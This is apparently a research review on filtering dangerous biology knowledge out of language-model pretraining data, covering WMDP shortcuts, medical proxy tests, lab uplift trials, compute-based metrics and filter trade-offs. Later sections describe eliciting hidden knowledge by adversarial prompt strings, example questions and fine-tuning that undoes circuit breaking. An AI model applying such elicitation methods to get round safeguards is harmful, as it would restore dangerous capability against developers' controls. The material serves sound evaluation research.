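O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. People who write multiple-choice questions tend to qualify the correct answer, which makes it longer. Their unfiltered model scored 52.8%, so picking the longest answer, which requires no biology, gets three quarters of the way from chance to that model's score. It also beats both of the study's main filtered models, which scored 39.9% and 41.2%. We cannot tell from these totals alone how much biology knowledge remains in the filtered models.

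To find out how many questions have such cues, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 had a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before WMDP came out in March 2024, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers. All three models got the same 405 questions right. We would expect only about 179 if their successes had been independent, so the models seem to have relied on mostly the same cues.

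A failed experiment from the same study suggests that familiarity with biological language also raises test scores. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target papers to contain false information, hoping that a model trained on them would be even less useful to an attacker. But fine-tuning the filtered models on the false papers often raised their scores. The rewriting may have left some true statements in place, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to use cues in the test.

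### The robust and cloze subsets

O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected versions of WMDP-Bio. For one, the robust subset, they removed the 405 questions that all three models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

The other version is a cloze test, in which the model never sees the options together. The researchers present the question with one answer at a time and compute:

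score of an answer = log P(answer | question) / length of the answer

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Without dividing by length, short answers would have an advantage, because each additional token lowers the probability of the whole answer. Some questions make no sense in this format, such as those with "both A and C" among the options. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 to identify 197 such questions and kept the other 1,076.

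| Questions | Number | Unfiltered | Strong Filter | Weak Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Guessable from the options | 405 | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Robust subset | 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Cloze subset | 1,076 | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

(Elsewhere the study gives slightly different robust scores, of 43.0%, 35.4% and 34.0%.)

The measured effect of the filters depends on the question format. On the robust subset, they removed about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. On the cloze subset, the Strong Filter removed all of that margin and the Weak Filter removed 84%. With 1,076 questions, a score near 25% has a standard error of 1.3 points, so neither filtered model's score is distinguishable from guessing.

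The robust subset probably understates the filters' effect, because it still contains cues that help models guess. We can calculate from the published figures that the three larger models scored 33.5%, 28.7% and 26.8% on the 868 remaining questions without seeing the questions. The best of these scores is about as high as the filtered models' scores when they saw the questions. These scores may understate how much a model can guess, because the subset includes only questions that at least one of the three models got wrong. Some of the filtered models' remaining margin above chance could therefore come from guessing, though a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be worse at guessing than one ten times its size.

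The cloze test has the opposite weakness. It is so hard that even the unfiltered model scores only about 36%, 11 points above chance. A filtered model could keep some relevant knowledge and still score 25%, because it must assign the right answer a high probability without comparing it to the alternatives. A model that knows nothing about the subject could also score above or below 25%, because it will pick whichever answer reads most naturally, and that answer may be right more or less often than chance.

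The 405 removed questions may not all have been bad. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) describe two ways a model can choose the right answer without seeing the question. Given the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling and use its knowledge to answer. To distinguish the two, Balepur and colleagues ask models to guess the missing question and check whether the guess matches the original. They did not examine WMDP, but their method would apply to it.

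The table suggests that many of the 405 questions do test knowledge. Filtering lowered scores on them by 24 points (Strong Filter) and 17 points (Weak Filter), compared with about 9 points on the robust subset. Filtering out virology text should have little effect on a model's ability to pick the longest answer. So either many of these questions are easy for a model that has read some virology, or their cues are useful only to a model that knows the field's vocabulary. In both cases, removing these questions discards some of the evidence that the filter worked. I would give most weight to the robust and cloze scores together, as rough bounds on the effect, and little to the total.

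### Medicine as a substitute target

Medicine has public exams, a huge literature and no secret material, so Rathi and Radford could test for medical knowledge openly. They defined it as knowledge useful in a clinic, including physiology and virology but not psychiatry or public health, based mostly on the topics in three existing medical tests. They measured the filters' effects with running text, exam questions and free-form answers.

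For running text, they measured cross-entropy loss on medical papers from PubMed. This measure works at every model size, but it makes loss masking look more effective than it is, because masking makes a high loss on medical tokens almost certain even if the model has learned something about medicine from them.

Exam questions are a fairer comparison, though only the 1.8-billion-parameter models were capable enough to be tested on them, and they first needed some training on the format. All the filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. A cloze version, which needed no such training, gave similar results. Both methods of token filtering lowered scores on the US exam more than document filtering did.

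Free-response questions come closest to how people use a model. Rathi and Radford trained the models to chat, then asked them medical questions that people often type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was relevant, coherent and correct. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food, while the model trained with loss masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media. On instructions unrelated to medicine, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

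The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. In the main text, Rathi and Radford write that token filtering made answers 10 times less correct and 4 times less relevant and coherent. The caption of the figure with the same results gives factors of up to 20 for correctness and up to 3 for relevance and coherence. If the text describes a typical case, "up to" could explain the caption's higher factor for correctness, but not its lower factor for relevance and coherence. Ratios like these are also unstable when the filtered score is close to zero. If the unfiltered model got 40% of its answers right, filtered scores of 4% and 2% would give factors of 10 and 20, although they differ by only two percentage points. It would be safer to report the scores themselves. In all the published figures, token filtering did severe damage and document filtering did less.

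### When results about medicine carry over to weapons

Medicine and weapons knowledge both consist largely of precise facts, and this similarity probably matters. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filters work well against precise facts, which a model can learn only from documents that state them, and badly against tendencies such as toxicity, which require no particular facts. A result on filtering medicine is therefore much stronger evidence about weapons knowledge than a result on insults would be.

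But medicine is far more common in the training data. Most documents in Rathi and Radford's corpus contain some medical text, whereas the mildest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed less than 1% of web documents. This difference could make either subject easier to filter. A model has fewer chances to learn a rare subject from text that the filter missed, but a few missed documents may make up a large share of everything written on it, and developers have fewer examples for training a classifier.

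Labels are also better for medicine than for weapons knowledge. Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4 to help label medical text for their classifiers, to remove stray material from the test texts, and to judge the free answers. The filter and the tests therefore rest on much the same definition of medicine. A developer filtering weapons knowledge can't count on such a close match between what the classifier recognises and what an attacker needs.

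Comparisons between filtering methods should carry over from medicine to weapons better than effect sizes do. If weapons knowledge is scattered through documents on other subjects, as medical knowledge is, token filtering should have the same advantage over document filtering in removing it. A developer can check whether it is scattered by labelling a sample of the corpus, without training any models. But a tenfold drop in correct medical answers is weak evidence of how far correct answers on weapons would fall.

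Medical exams and consumer health questions also mostly test what a model can explain. An attacker would need help with laboratory work, which neither Rathi and Radford's tests nor WMDP measures directly.

### From proxy facts to dangerous facts

A lower WMDP score shows that a filter has made the world safer only if three assumptions hold, any of which can be false on its own: that a model lacking the proxy facts also lacks the dangerous ones, that lacking the dangerous facts makes it less helpful with real tasks, and that the lost help would have added to the danger.

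Li and colleagues tested whether accuracy on the public WMDP-Bio questions tracks accuracy on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. They gave the withheld questions to two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, before and after applying their own unlearning method. Unlearning lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% for Zephyr and from 76.3% to 30.9% for Yi. Both before and after, each model's accuracy on the withheld questions was similar to its accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

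This evidence is encouraging but limited. With 122 questions, a score of 65% has a standard error of 4.3 points, so moderate differences between the two sets would be hard to detect. The same team wrote both sets in the same format, so the questions may share the same cues. The unlearning method was also very unselective. It lowered Zephyr's score on MMLU's introductory virology questions from 52% to 23%, slightly below chance. A method that removes that much knowledge of virology will almost inevitably remove the withheld facts too. A more selective filter might remove the facts in WMDP and leave the withheld ones.

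The filters in *Deep Ignorance* could have this problem, because O'Brien and colleagues built them from WMDP papers, including those that Li and colleagues used to write the questions. The filters are likely to be especially good at finding text about the facts in the test. I doubt this explains most of the fall in WMDP scores, since the blocklist removed more than 8% of all documents and must have reached far beyond those papers. But it does mean the fall may overstate the reduction in related dangerous knowledge.

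Researchers could check this without secret questions. WMDP-Bio has six categories, including viral vectors, reverse genetics (constructing viruses from their genetic sequence) and the history of bioweapons. If a filter built from papers on some of these categories also lowered scores on the others, we would have better reason to think it also removes dangerous facts that nobody has put in a public test.

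### From facts to practical help

Helping someone work with viruses requires practical knowledge as well as facts about viruses. Experiments fail for reasons that papers rarely discuss but experienced researchers learn to recognise. Götting and colleagues (2025) built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure this practical knowledge. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover problems that arise in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialties.

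The virology test is much harder than WMDP. GPT-4 scored 82% on WMDP-Bio in 2024, while OpenAI's later o3 scored 43.8% on the virology test, which still beat 94% of the experts. A model can thus know most of the facts in WMDP and still lack much of the practical knowledge. The greater worry for a filter is that a model might lose the facts in WMDP but keep a general ability to diagnose failed experiments, learned from harmless text about cell culture or laboratory equipment. Running the virology test on paired models would help settle this, but the models in *Deep Ignorance* process only text and have no training as assistants.

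The Virology Capabilities Test is still a written exam. The best evidence on physical laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026). They assigned 153 novices to use either language models or the internet alone, then had them attempt laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps of viral reverse genetics. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not significant.

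Participants with models did better on four of the five tasks, so the trial does not show that the models were useless. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without models, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have lowered the success rate modestly or raised it substantially.

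Even so, these results are weaker than the written tests would suggest. Models from the same period outscored most virologists on questions about laboratory problems, yet they did not reliably help novices complete the work. Perhaps novices don't know what to ask, can't describe what went wrong, or lack manual skills that written answers can't teach. An experienced biologist might benefit more from the same models. The trial is also dated, because much stronger models have appeared since mid-2025.

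Earlier trials used written tasks and also found little benefit from access to a model. In 2024, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, had teams plan biological attacks with or without a language model, and expert graders saw no significant difference in how viable the plans were. The same year, OpenAI ran a trial in which 100 people had either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not significant. The models in both trials were far weaker than those of 2025, so we can learn little about current risks from these results.

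Human trials also put a limit on what a filter can achieve. If an unfiltered model gives an attacker no help beyond the internet, filtering it cannot reduce the help, however far its WMDP score falls. More generally:

hazard reduction ≤ hazard with the unfiltered model − hazard with no model

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, a rough 95% interval for the effect of language models on completing the core tasks runs from −9 to +6 percentage points. Even a perfect filter would therefore probably have lowered the completion rate for novices using those models by no more than about 6 points, assuming that the filtered model didn't actively mislead them and leave them worse off than with no model. But the completion rate without models was only 6.6%, so the models could still have nearly doubled it.

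### From practical help to added danger

Help with a laboratory task adds danger only if it leads to more attacks or worse ones. One objection to WMDP is that attackers may fail for lack of equipment and materials, whatever a model tells them. Li and colleagues answer that laboratory automation and outsourcing may remove these obstacles, and that some knowledge, such as the weaknesses in DNA order screening, helps people get around them. They add that knowledge of a more dangerous pathogen raises the expected harm even if the other obstacles remain.

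We can see what is at stake by writing the expected harm as a product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it does

A filter could affect how many people try to cause harm, how likely they are to succeed, and how dangerous an agent they choose. Fewer people may try if no model encourages them to think they can succeed, and those who do try may settle for a less dangerous agent. Laboratory trials measure only the chance of success, and only for the kind of people who take part. WMDP scores don't measure any of the three directly.

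It also matters whether an attacker could find the same information elsewhere. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some WMDP categories mostly test knowledge that a low-skilled person can find through routine online searches. Removing such knowledge lowers a model's score, but an attacker with a search engine loses little except convenience. Removing knowledge that is scattered across many specialist papers, or that people usually learn from colleagues, probably reduces danger more. Reporting WMDP results by category would at least separate the searchable facts from the rest.

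The most direct test of a filter would be a trial with three groups of novices: one with the unfiltered model, one with its filtered counterpart and one with only the internet. Comparing the first two groups would show how much practical help the filter removes, and the third would show how much there was to remove. Such a trial would have to be large, because success is rare. To detect a fall in the completion rate from 10% to 5% with 80% probability, it would need:

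(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.05² ≈ 430 people in each group

That is nearly three times as many people per group as Hong and colleagues had in their whole trial. The trial would need fewer people if it measured how far each participant gets instead of whether they finish. It would also need a pair of models good enough that novices would want their help, and the filtered models released so far are too weak.

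## Putting cost and benefit on a common scale

A developer choosing a filter would like to subtract its harms from its benefits, but the raw measurements have different units. Accuracy is measured in percentage points, with a floor at chance and a ceiling at 100%. Cross-entropy loss is measured in nats and has no upper limit. Written answers are rated on whatever scale the judge uses.

Even two accuracies aren't directly comparable. The Strong Filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions by 12.9 points and the MMLU score by 1.7 points. But the unfiltered model scored 27.8 points above chance on the WMDP questions and only 19.9 above chance on MMLU, so each point lost on MMLU was a larger share of the model's margin over chance. The filter removed 46% of that margin on the WMDP questions and 9% on MMLU.

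### Accuracy above chance

Chen and colleagues put all their multiple-choice results on this scale:

score = (accuracy with filter − chance) / (accuracy without filter − chance)

A score of 1 means that the filter changed nothing, and 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing. In Anthropic's experiment, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with chance at 25%:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

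The filter therefore removed a third of the margin, which is the 33% reduction in the study's summary. A drop of 2.9 points amounts to a third because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance. If we assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options, the unfiltered model knew 11.6% of the answers and the filtered model knew 7.7%.

How certain the 33% is depends on the unexplained errors of ±0.4 points. They are too small to cover the choice of questions, but they may describe variation between repeated evaluations. For independent errors, the usual approximation for a ratio gives:

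error of the score ≈ 0.67 × √((0.4/5.8)² + (0.4/8.7)²) ≈ 0.055

The reduction is then 33% ± 5.5 percentage points, where the ±5.5 is the same kind of error as the original ±0.4, whichever kind that is. The last two rows of the table instead show the uncertainty from the choice of questions, assuming the test consisted of WMDP's 1,681 biology and chemistry questions.

| Source of error | 95% interval for the reduction |
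|---|---|
| ±0.4 is already a 95% interval | 28% to 39% |
| ±0.4 is one standard error | 23% to 44% |
| Choice of questions, unpaired | 3% to 64% |
| Choice of questions, paired, exactly one model right on 20% | 12% to 55% |

The filter probably lowered the score, but "a third" could easily be a seventh or a half if we generalise beyond these questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends publishing the correlation between two models' scores along with the standard error of their difference, which would let readers replace the assumed 20% with the actual value.

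The scale becomes unstable when the unfiltered model is close to chance. A drop of 2.9 points is a 73% reduction for a model that starts at 29%, and a 6% reduction for one that starts at 75%. The reduction also depends on the floor, because a model without the relevant knowledge can score above 25%, as the longest-answer trick showed. If such a model would score 28% on Anthropic's test, the two accuracies from that test would imply a reduction of 51%. Reports should therefore give both accuracies with any relative reduction, so that readers can see how small the denominator is.

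For prose and code, Chen and colleagues measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower perplexity is better, so they reversed its direction:

score = 2 − (perplexity with filter / perplexity without filter)

A score of 1 again means no change, but 0 now means perplexity has doubled, which happens when the loss rises by 0.69 nats. A model whose loss rises that much can still be far better than guessing. The score also has no lower bound. Chen and colleagues plot both kinds of score on the same axes, but scores of 0.95 on code and 0.95 on chemistry questions don't mean that the two abilities declined equally.

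### From loss to compute

Differences in loss are also hard to compare, because the same reduction takes more data and compute as a model gets better. *Beyond Data Filtering* notes that reducing the loss from 10 to 9 takes far less of both than reducing it from 3 to 2. Several studies therefore convert each loss into the training compute that an unfiltered model would need to reach it.

The conversion relies on a regularity that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, documented. Loss falls as a power of training compute, and some of the trends they measured hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. If C is compute, L is loss, and A and α are constants fitted to unfiltered models, then:

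L = A × C^(−α), so C = (A / L)^(1/α)

Dividing the compute for the filtered model's loss by the compute for the unfiltered model's loss removes A:

compute ratio = (unfiltered loss / filtered loss)^(1/α)

Suppose that α is 0.1 and that a fully trained unfiltered model has a loss of 2.50 on medical text, while the filtered model has a loss of 2.75. The ratio is (2.50 / 2.75)^10, or 0.39, so the unfiltered model reached a loss of 2.75 after 39% of its training.

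Studies express this result in three ways that run in different directions:

- Roland and colleagues use the compute ratio itself. It is 1 when the filter has no effect and approaches 0 as the filter removes more. A developer wants a low ratio in the target domain and a ratio of at least 1 everywhere else.
- Rathi and Radford report a compute slowdown, such as 2.6× in our example. Here a higher number means more removal. Their written definition divides the unfiltered model's compute by the filtered model's, which gives a number below 1, so the "×" figures they quote must be its inverse.
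- *Beyond Data Filtering* reports a compute penalty, which is 1 minus the ratio, or 61% in our example. A negative penalty means that the filtered model is better than the unfiltered one.

The next table starts from the same unfiltered loss of 2.50 and shows how quickly the numbers grow. The losses and exponents are illustrative.

| Filtered loss | Compute ratio, α = 0.1 | Penalty, α = 0.1 | Slowdown, α = 0.1 | Slowdown, α = 0.05 |
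|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55 | 0.82 | 18% | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| 2.75 | 0.39 | 61% | 2.6× | 6.7× |
| 3.25 | 0.07 | 93% | 14× | 190× |
| 3.75 | 0.02 | 98% | 58× | 3,300× |

Because α is small, the exponent 1/α is large, so a loss 1.5 times as high becomes a slowdown of thousands of times. The large exponent also magnifies errors in the fit. If the true α in the last column were 0.055 instead of 0.05, the slowdown would be about 1,600× instead of 3,300×. Large slowdowns are therefore order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

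The first row shows that a small drop in the score for harmless abilities can represent a lot of compute. A rise of 0.05 nats here amounts to wasting 18% of the training compute, even though it still scores 0.95 on Anthropic's perplexity scale. Both descriptions are accurate, because a user might never notice the difference but a developer would have to pay for the wasted compute.

### Two ways to fit the curve

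Roland and colleagues fit the curve to the training run of an unfiltered model of the same size. They measure its loss on each subject about 100 times during training and fit:

L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, which is proportional to compute when the model's size is fixed, and s₀ adjusts the shape of the curve early in training. Solving for s converts any loss into an equivalent number of steps:

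s = (A / L)^(1/α) − s₀

They then divide the filtered model's equivalent steps by the unfiltered model's. For the unfiltered model, they use the steps the fitted curve gives for its final loss, rather than the steps it actually took, so that errors in the fit partly cancel. The curve has no lower limit on loss, which is unrealistic because no model can predict text perfectly, but this means that a filtered model that beats the unfiltered one still gets a finite ratio above 1.

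Rathi and Radford instead trained a series of unfiltered models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, each for about as long as suits its size. They plotted loss against compute on logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line, and read off how much compute an unfiltered model needs to match each filtered model's loss. A large model early in training has usually used more compute to reach a given loss than a small model trained to completion. The same gap in loss should therefore produce a larger slowdown with this method than with Roland and colleagues' method, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

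The unfiltered models also cover a limited range of compute. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size in this series, so the largest unfiltered model used about 890 times as much as the smallest. Any greater slowdown, including the 7,000-fold figure for the largest model with token removal, seems to depend on extending the line below the smallest model. Power laws are least reliable there, because they predict that loss rises without limit as compute approaches zero, while an untrained model has a finite loss.

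### What a high loss can hide

Converting loss into compute doesn't correct flaws in the loss, such as its bias in favour of loss masking. Suppose a masked model has learned from context which drug treats which disease, but gives every drug name a thousandth of the probability it should, because training never rewarded it for producing one. Its loss on those names rises by ln(1000), or 6.9 nats, even though it still ranks the right drug above the wrong ones. On the compute scale, this would look like an enormous loss of knowledge.

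*Beyond Data Filtering* reduces this problem by calibrating each model before measuring it. After pretraining, the researchers train one adjustment per token that makes the token more or less likely in every context. This can restore the general frequency of drug names, but it can't teach the model which name belongs in which sentence, so the loss that remains is better evidence of missing knowledge.

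Averaging over a whole text can also make a filter look weaker than it is. In an experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues found that filtering gave a compute ratio of 0.96 on ordinary topics and 0.78 on the withheld ones. Most of the words in a story about aliens also appear in other stories, which is why the second figure seems high for models that had never seen the withheld topics in training. They also looked at individual tokens in a few scientific sentences. In a sentence about a herpes virus, the loss rose on terms such as "latency" and "viral" and hardly at all on the grammatical words. The compute ratio for a subject therefore depends on how much of the test text is specific to that subject.

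Exams provide a check on these results, but they can't measure further loss of knowledge once a model is guessing. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal, yet both models scored close to chance on the Indian medical entrance questions. The difference in slowdown could reflect knowledge that the exam is too hard to detect, or it could partly reflect the advantage that using loss as the measure gives to token filtering. I trust the compute scale more for ranking filters of the same kind than for estimating how much less a user could learn from one model than from another.

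### Trade-off curves

Testing a filter at a single threshold shows only one combination of harm reduction and damage. To see others, researchers train a model at each of several thresholds and plot the ability the filter targets against a harmless one. As the threshold falls, the filter deletes more text, and the models usually get worse at both.

One filter dominates another if it preserves at least as much harmless ability at every level of target ability that both can reach, and more at some level. A developer who cares only about these two abilities should choose the dominant filter, however they weigh one against the other. Dominance also doesn't depend on the scale, because converting loss into compute never changes which of two models is better at either ability.

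In Rathi and Radford's comparison at 521 million parameters, token filtering consistently gave lower biology loss than document filtering at equal medical loss.

Medical loss favours token filtering, which could explain part of the result. But the exam scores, which don't depend on medical loss, also support it. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on the US medical exam and on MMLU's medical questions, and about equally well on the harmless subjects. This comparison covers only one threshold for each filter, so it supports the finding that token filtering dominates but doesn't establish it for a whole curve.

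Chen and colleagues drew such curves for their filters, with WMDP on one axis and chemistry and biology questions on the other. One variant added a list of names associated with weapons to their small fine-tuned classifier, so that either could flag a document. Neither this variant nor the classifier alone had a consistently better trade-off.

The 33% result comes from one point on such a curve, at a threshold of 0.939. Researchers who choose a threshold after seeing the scores will tend to pick one where chance has made the filter look good. A new pair of training runs at the chosen threshold would give a fairer estimate.

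The choice of harmless ability can reverse a comparison between filters, so a claim that one filter dominates another holds only for the abilities measured. *Beyond Data Filtering* compares two ways of removing biology from models with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The weak filter deletes only articles classified as biology, while the strict filter also deletes those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Each curve plots one model over the course of its training, rather than one filter at different thresholds. The strict filter removed more biology at equal loss on general subjects such as history and culture, but the weak filter had the better trade-off at equal loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

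When two curves cross, some researchers summarise each by the area under it. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) rank unlearning methods this way in *Forget What Comes Next*. They point out that most comparisons use a single version of each model, and that the rule for selecting it can change which method seems best. Using the area avoids that choice but averages over settings that no developer would use, so a method that is excellent at the one setting a developer needs can rank below one that is mediocre everywhere. Curves also take far more compute to produce for filters than for unlearning, because every threshold needs another pretraining run.

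Outsiders can seldom make such comparisons for released models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, often omit how much data a filter removed and how much compute the filtering used.

### How much lost science is worth how much safety

After we discard every dominated filter, any remaining filter that offers more safety also costs more. Choosing among them requires a weight for safety against cost, which we can't get by measuring the models. Roland and colleagues likewise conclude that the objectives of capability control, which include training cost, robustness and the abilities themselves, cannot be reduced to a single metric.

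The two Wikipedia filters show what is at stake. The figures are compute penalties.

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology (target) | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% |

Leaving general knowledge aside, the strict filter removes one more point of biology than the weak filter and lowers scores in the adjacent subjects by 60 more points. Evaluators who accept every measurement in the table can still choose different filters. One who values a point of removal ten times as much as a point of adjacent knowledge will choose the weak filter, because 10 is less than 60, while one who values it a hundred times as much will choose the strict filter.

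The weights also depend on the scale. The strict filter raises the slowdown in biology from about 20× to 25×, which sounds larger than the same change expressed as one percentage point. An evaluator's claim that safety matters ten times as much as science is therefore ambiguous unless they specify the units.

A classifier's threshold contains a similar judgement. Suppose p is the probability that a document is dangerous, M is the harm from leaving a dangerous document in, and F is the harm from deleting a harmless one. Deleting the document is the better choice when:

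p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

Doctors face the same choice when deciding whom to test. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which means he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. An evaluator who considers missing a dangerous document four times as bad as deleting a harmless one would likewise set the threshold at 0.20, and one who considers it 99 times as bad would set it at 0.01. Only the second evaluator would delete a document with a 10% chance of being dangerous.

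We can apply this formula in reverse to see how real thresholds weigh the two errors. *Deep Ignorance* used a classifier threshold of 0.0105, which would imply that a missed document is about 94 times as bad as a wrongful deletion. Anthropic's threshold of 0.939 would imply that a wrongful deletion is about 15 times as bad as a miss. These ratios are not reliable estimates of what either team believed, because classifier scores are rarely accurate probabilities and Chen and colleagues looked at the trained models' results across thresholds. But they show how much a threshold can differ from the one its developer's stated priorities would suggest.

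The harm from a document the filter misses also depends on the rest of the training data. If a thousand pages explain a fact, deleting one achieves almost nothing, but deleting the last remaining one may keep the model from learning the fact. A developer therefore has to assign the final weights to abilities or their consequences rather than to documents.

To compare consequences, suppose a filter lowers the yearly chance of an attack that would kill ten million people by one in a million. It then saves ten lives a year on average. If removing the biology data slows medical research enough to cause more than ten extra deaths a year, the filter does more harm than good by this count. Another evaluator might put the reduction at one in 100,000, which would raise the break-even point to 100 deaths a year, or might give extra weight to preventing catastrophes. We can't determine from WMDP scores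 or compute ratios which of the two probabilities is closer to the truth.

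## Telling ignorance from silence and from a weak test

A model can fail a question even though its weights hold the answer, but on every scale described so far, a low score in the target domain counts as missing knowledge. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because retraining may remove whatever keeps the model from giving an answer it knows.

### Three models with the same wrong answer

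*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses the example of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. A model can work out the era from general knowledge, but not the year. Suppose three models all answer 1949, which is wrong. The first is ignorant, meaning it never learned the year. The second is suppressed, meaning it learned the year but later training keeps it from giving the right answer. The third is unpractised, meaning nothing blocks its knowledge but it can't handle the test, perhaps because it hasn't learned to reply with the letter of an option. Rathi and Radford had this problem with their largest models, which they had to give some training on the exam format before testing.

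Deeb and Roger define the removal of a fact by imagining that the fact had been different. If the organization really dated from 1949, the weights of an ignorant model would be no different, apart from the random variation between training runs. Writing θ for the weights and Y for the correct answer, the condition is:

I(θ; Y) = 0

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) states a similar condition for a model's internal representation of a question. The condition is that no decoder can predict the answer from the representation better than a guess based only on how common each answer is. If one particular decoder fails, the information may still be there in a form that this decoder can't read.

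Nobody can check every decoder or rerun history, so researchers look for behavior that differs between the three models. The table shows the expected result of each test in a clean case.

| Test | Ignorant | Suppressed | Unpractised | Pairs it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original question | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | None |
| Practice with the format on harmless questions | No gain | Usually little gain | Gain | Unpractised/ignorant, unpractised/suppressed |
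| Example questions in the prompt | No gain | Possible gain | Gain | Unpractised/ignorant, sometimes suppressed/ignorant |
| Adversarial prompts | No gain | Often a gain | Possible gain | Suppressed/ignorant |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated prose | No gain | Gain | No gain | Suppressed/ignorant, suppressed/unpractised |
| Training on some target facts, testing on independent ones | No gain | Gain | Gain | Ignorant/suppressed, ignorant/unpractised |
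| Reading the answer from internal activations | No signal | Signal | Signal | Ignorant/suppressed, ignorant/unpractised |

When a model that has gone through unlearning fails a test, the main alternative explanation to ignorance is suppression, meaning that the model has the knowledge but doesn't show it. Suppression is less likely in a filtered model, because nothing in its training rewards withholding answers. Lack of practice with exam questions is a more serious possibility for a filtered model, since a filter that deletes biology text may also delete biology exams.

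### Practice with the format

To test this possibility, O'Brien and colleagues further trained the unfiltered model and the Weak Filter model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents (about 35.5 million tokens) from MMLU's training questions. They first filtered these documents with the blocklist so that the extra training would not teach the missing biology. The table shows accuracy on the robust subset of WMDP-Bio.

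| Model | Before practice | After practice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.6% | 45.6% | +2.1 |
| Weak Filter | 33.9% | 35.8% | +2.0 |
| Gap | 9.7 points | 9.8 points | +0.1 |

A filtered model that had learned the answers and only lacked practice should have gained more than the unfiltered one and closed part of the gap. With 868 questions, a narrowing of a few points could have gone undetected, but lack of practice clearly doesn't explain most of the gap.

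Practice also lowered the MMLU scores of both models, by 2.1 points for the unfiltered model and 3.2 for the filtered one, although the practice material came from MMLU itself. If the models had struggled with the format, practice should have raised their scores. O'Brien and colleagues point out that both models had already seen the format many times, since the annealing data included 8.4 billion tokens of instruction-following text. The experiment therefore confirms that these two models were already practised in the format. It would be more informative for a model whose training data contained few exams.

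The cloze scores, which don't depend on choosing a letter, support the same conclusion, because the filtered models are close to chance there too.

### Example questions and adversarial prompts

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to draw out knowledge through the prompt alone. In one test, they placed 16 questions with correct answers before each new question. In another, they ran an automated search for a string of text that makes correct answers more likely across many questions. For comparison, they ran both tests on the unfiltered model and on versions of it treated with circuit breaking, the post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material.

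With example questions, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but above the circuit-broken ones. With adversarial strings, they scored below the circuit-broken ones on average. The filtered models were most resistant on the cloze test.

A gain from example questions is hard to interpret. The examples might bring out knowledge that the model rarely uses, but they also show how correct answers on the test tend to be phrased, and a model can score well above chance on WMDP from such patterns alone. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to the filtered models, they became resistant to the example questions. Circuit breaking can only block something a model has, so the filtered models must have had a remnant of virology, a skill at guessing from biological vocabulary, the ability to learn from the biology in the examples themselves, or something else that the examples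 could draw on.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

The strongest evidence that the filtered models are not suppressing knowledge comes from fine-tuning on WikiText, a set of largely unrelated Wikipedia articles. This fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking. But when O'Brien and colleagues tried it on the filtered models, with the same settings as in their attacks with biology papers, the models' WMDP-Bio scores did not change.

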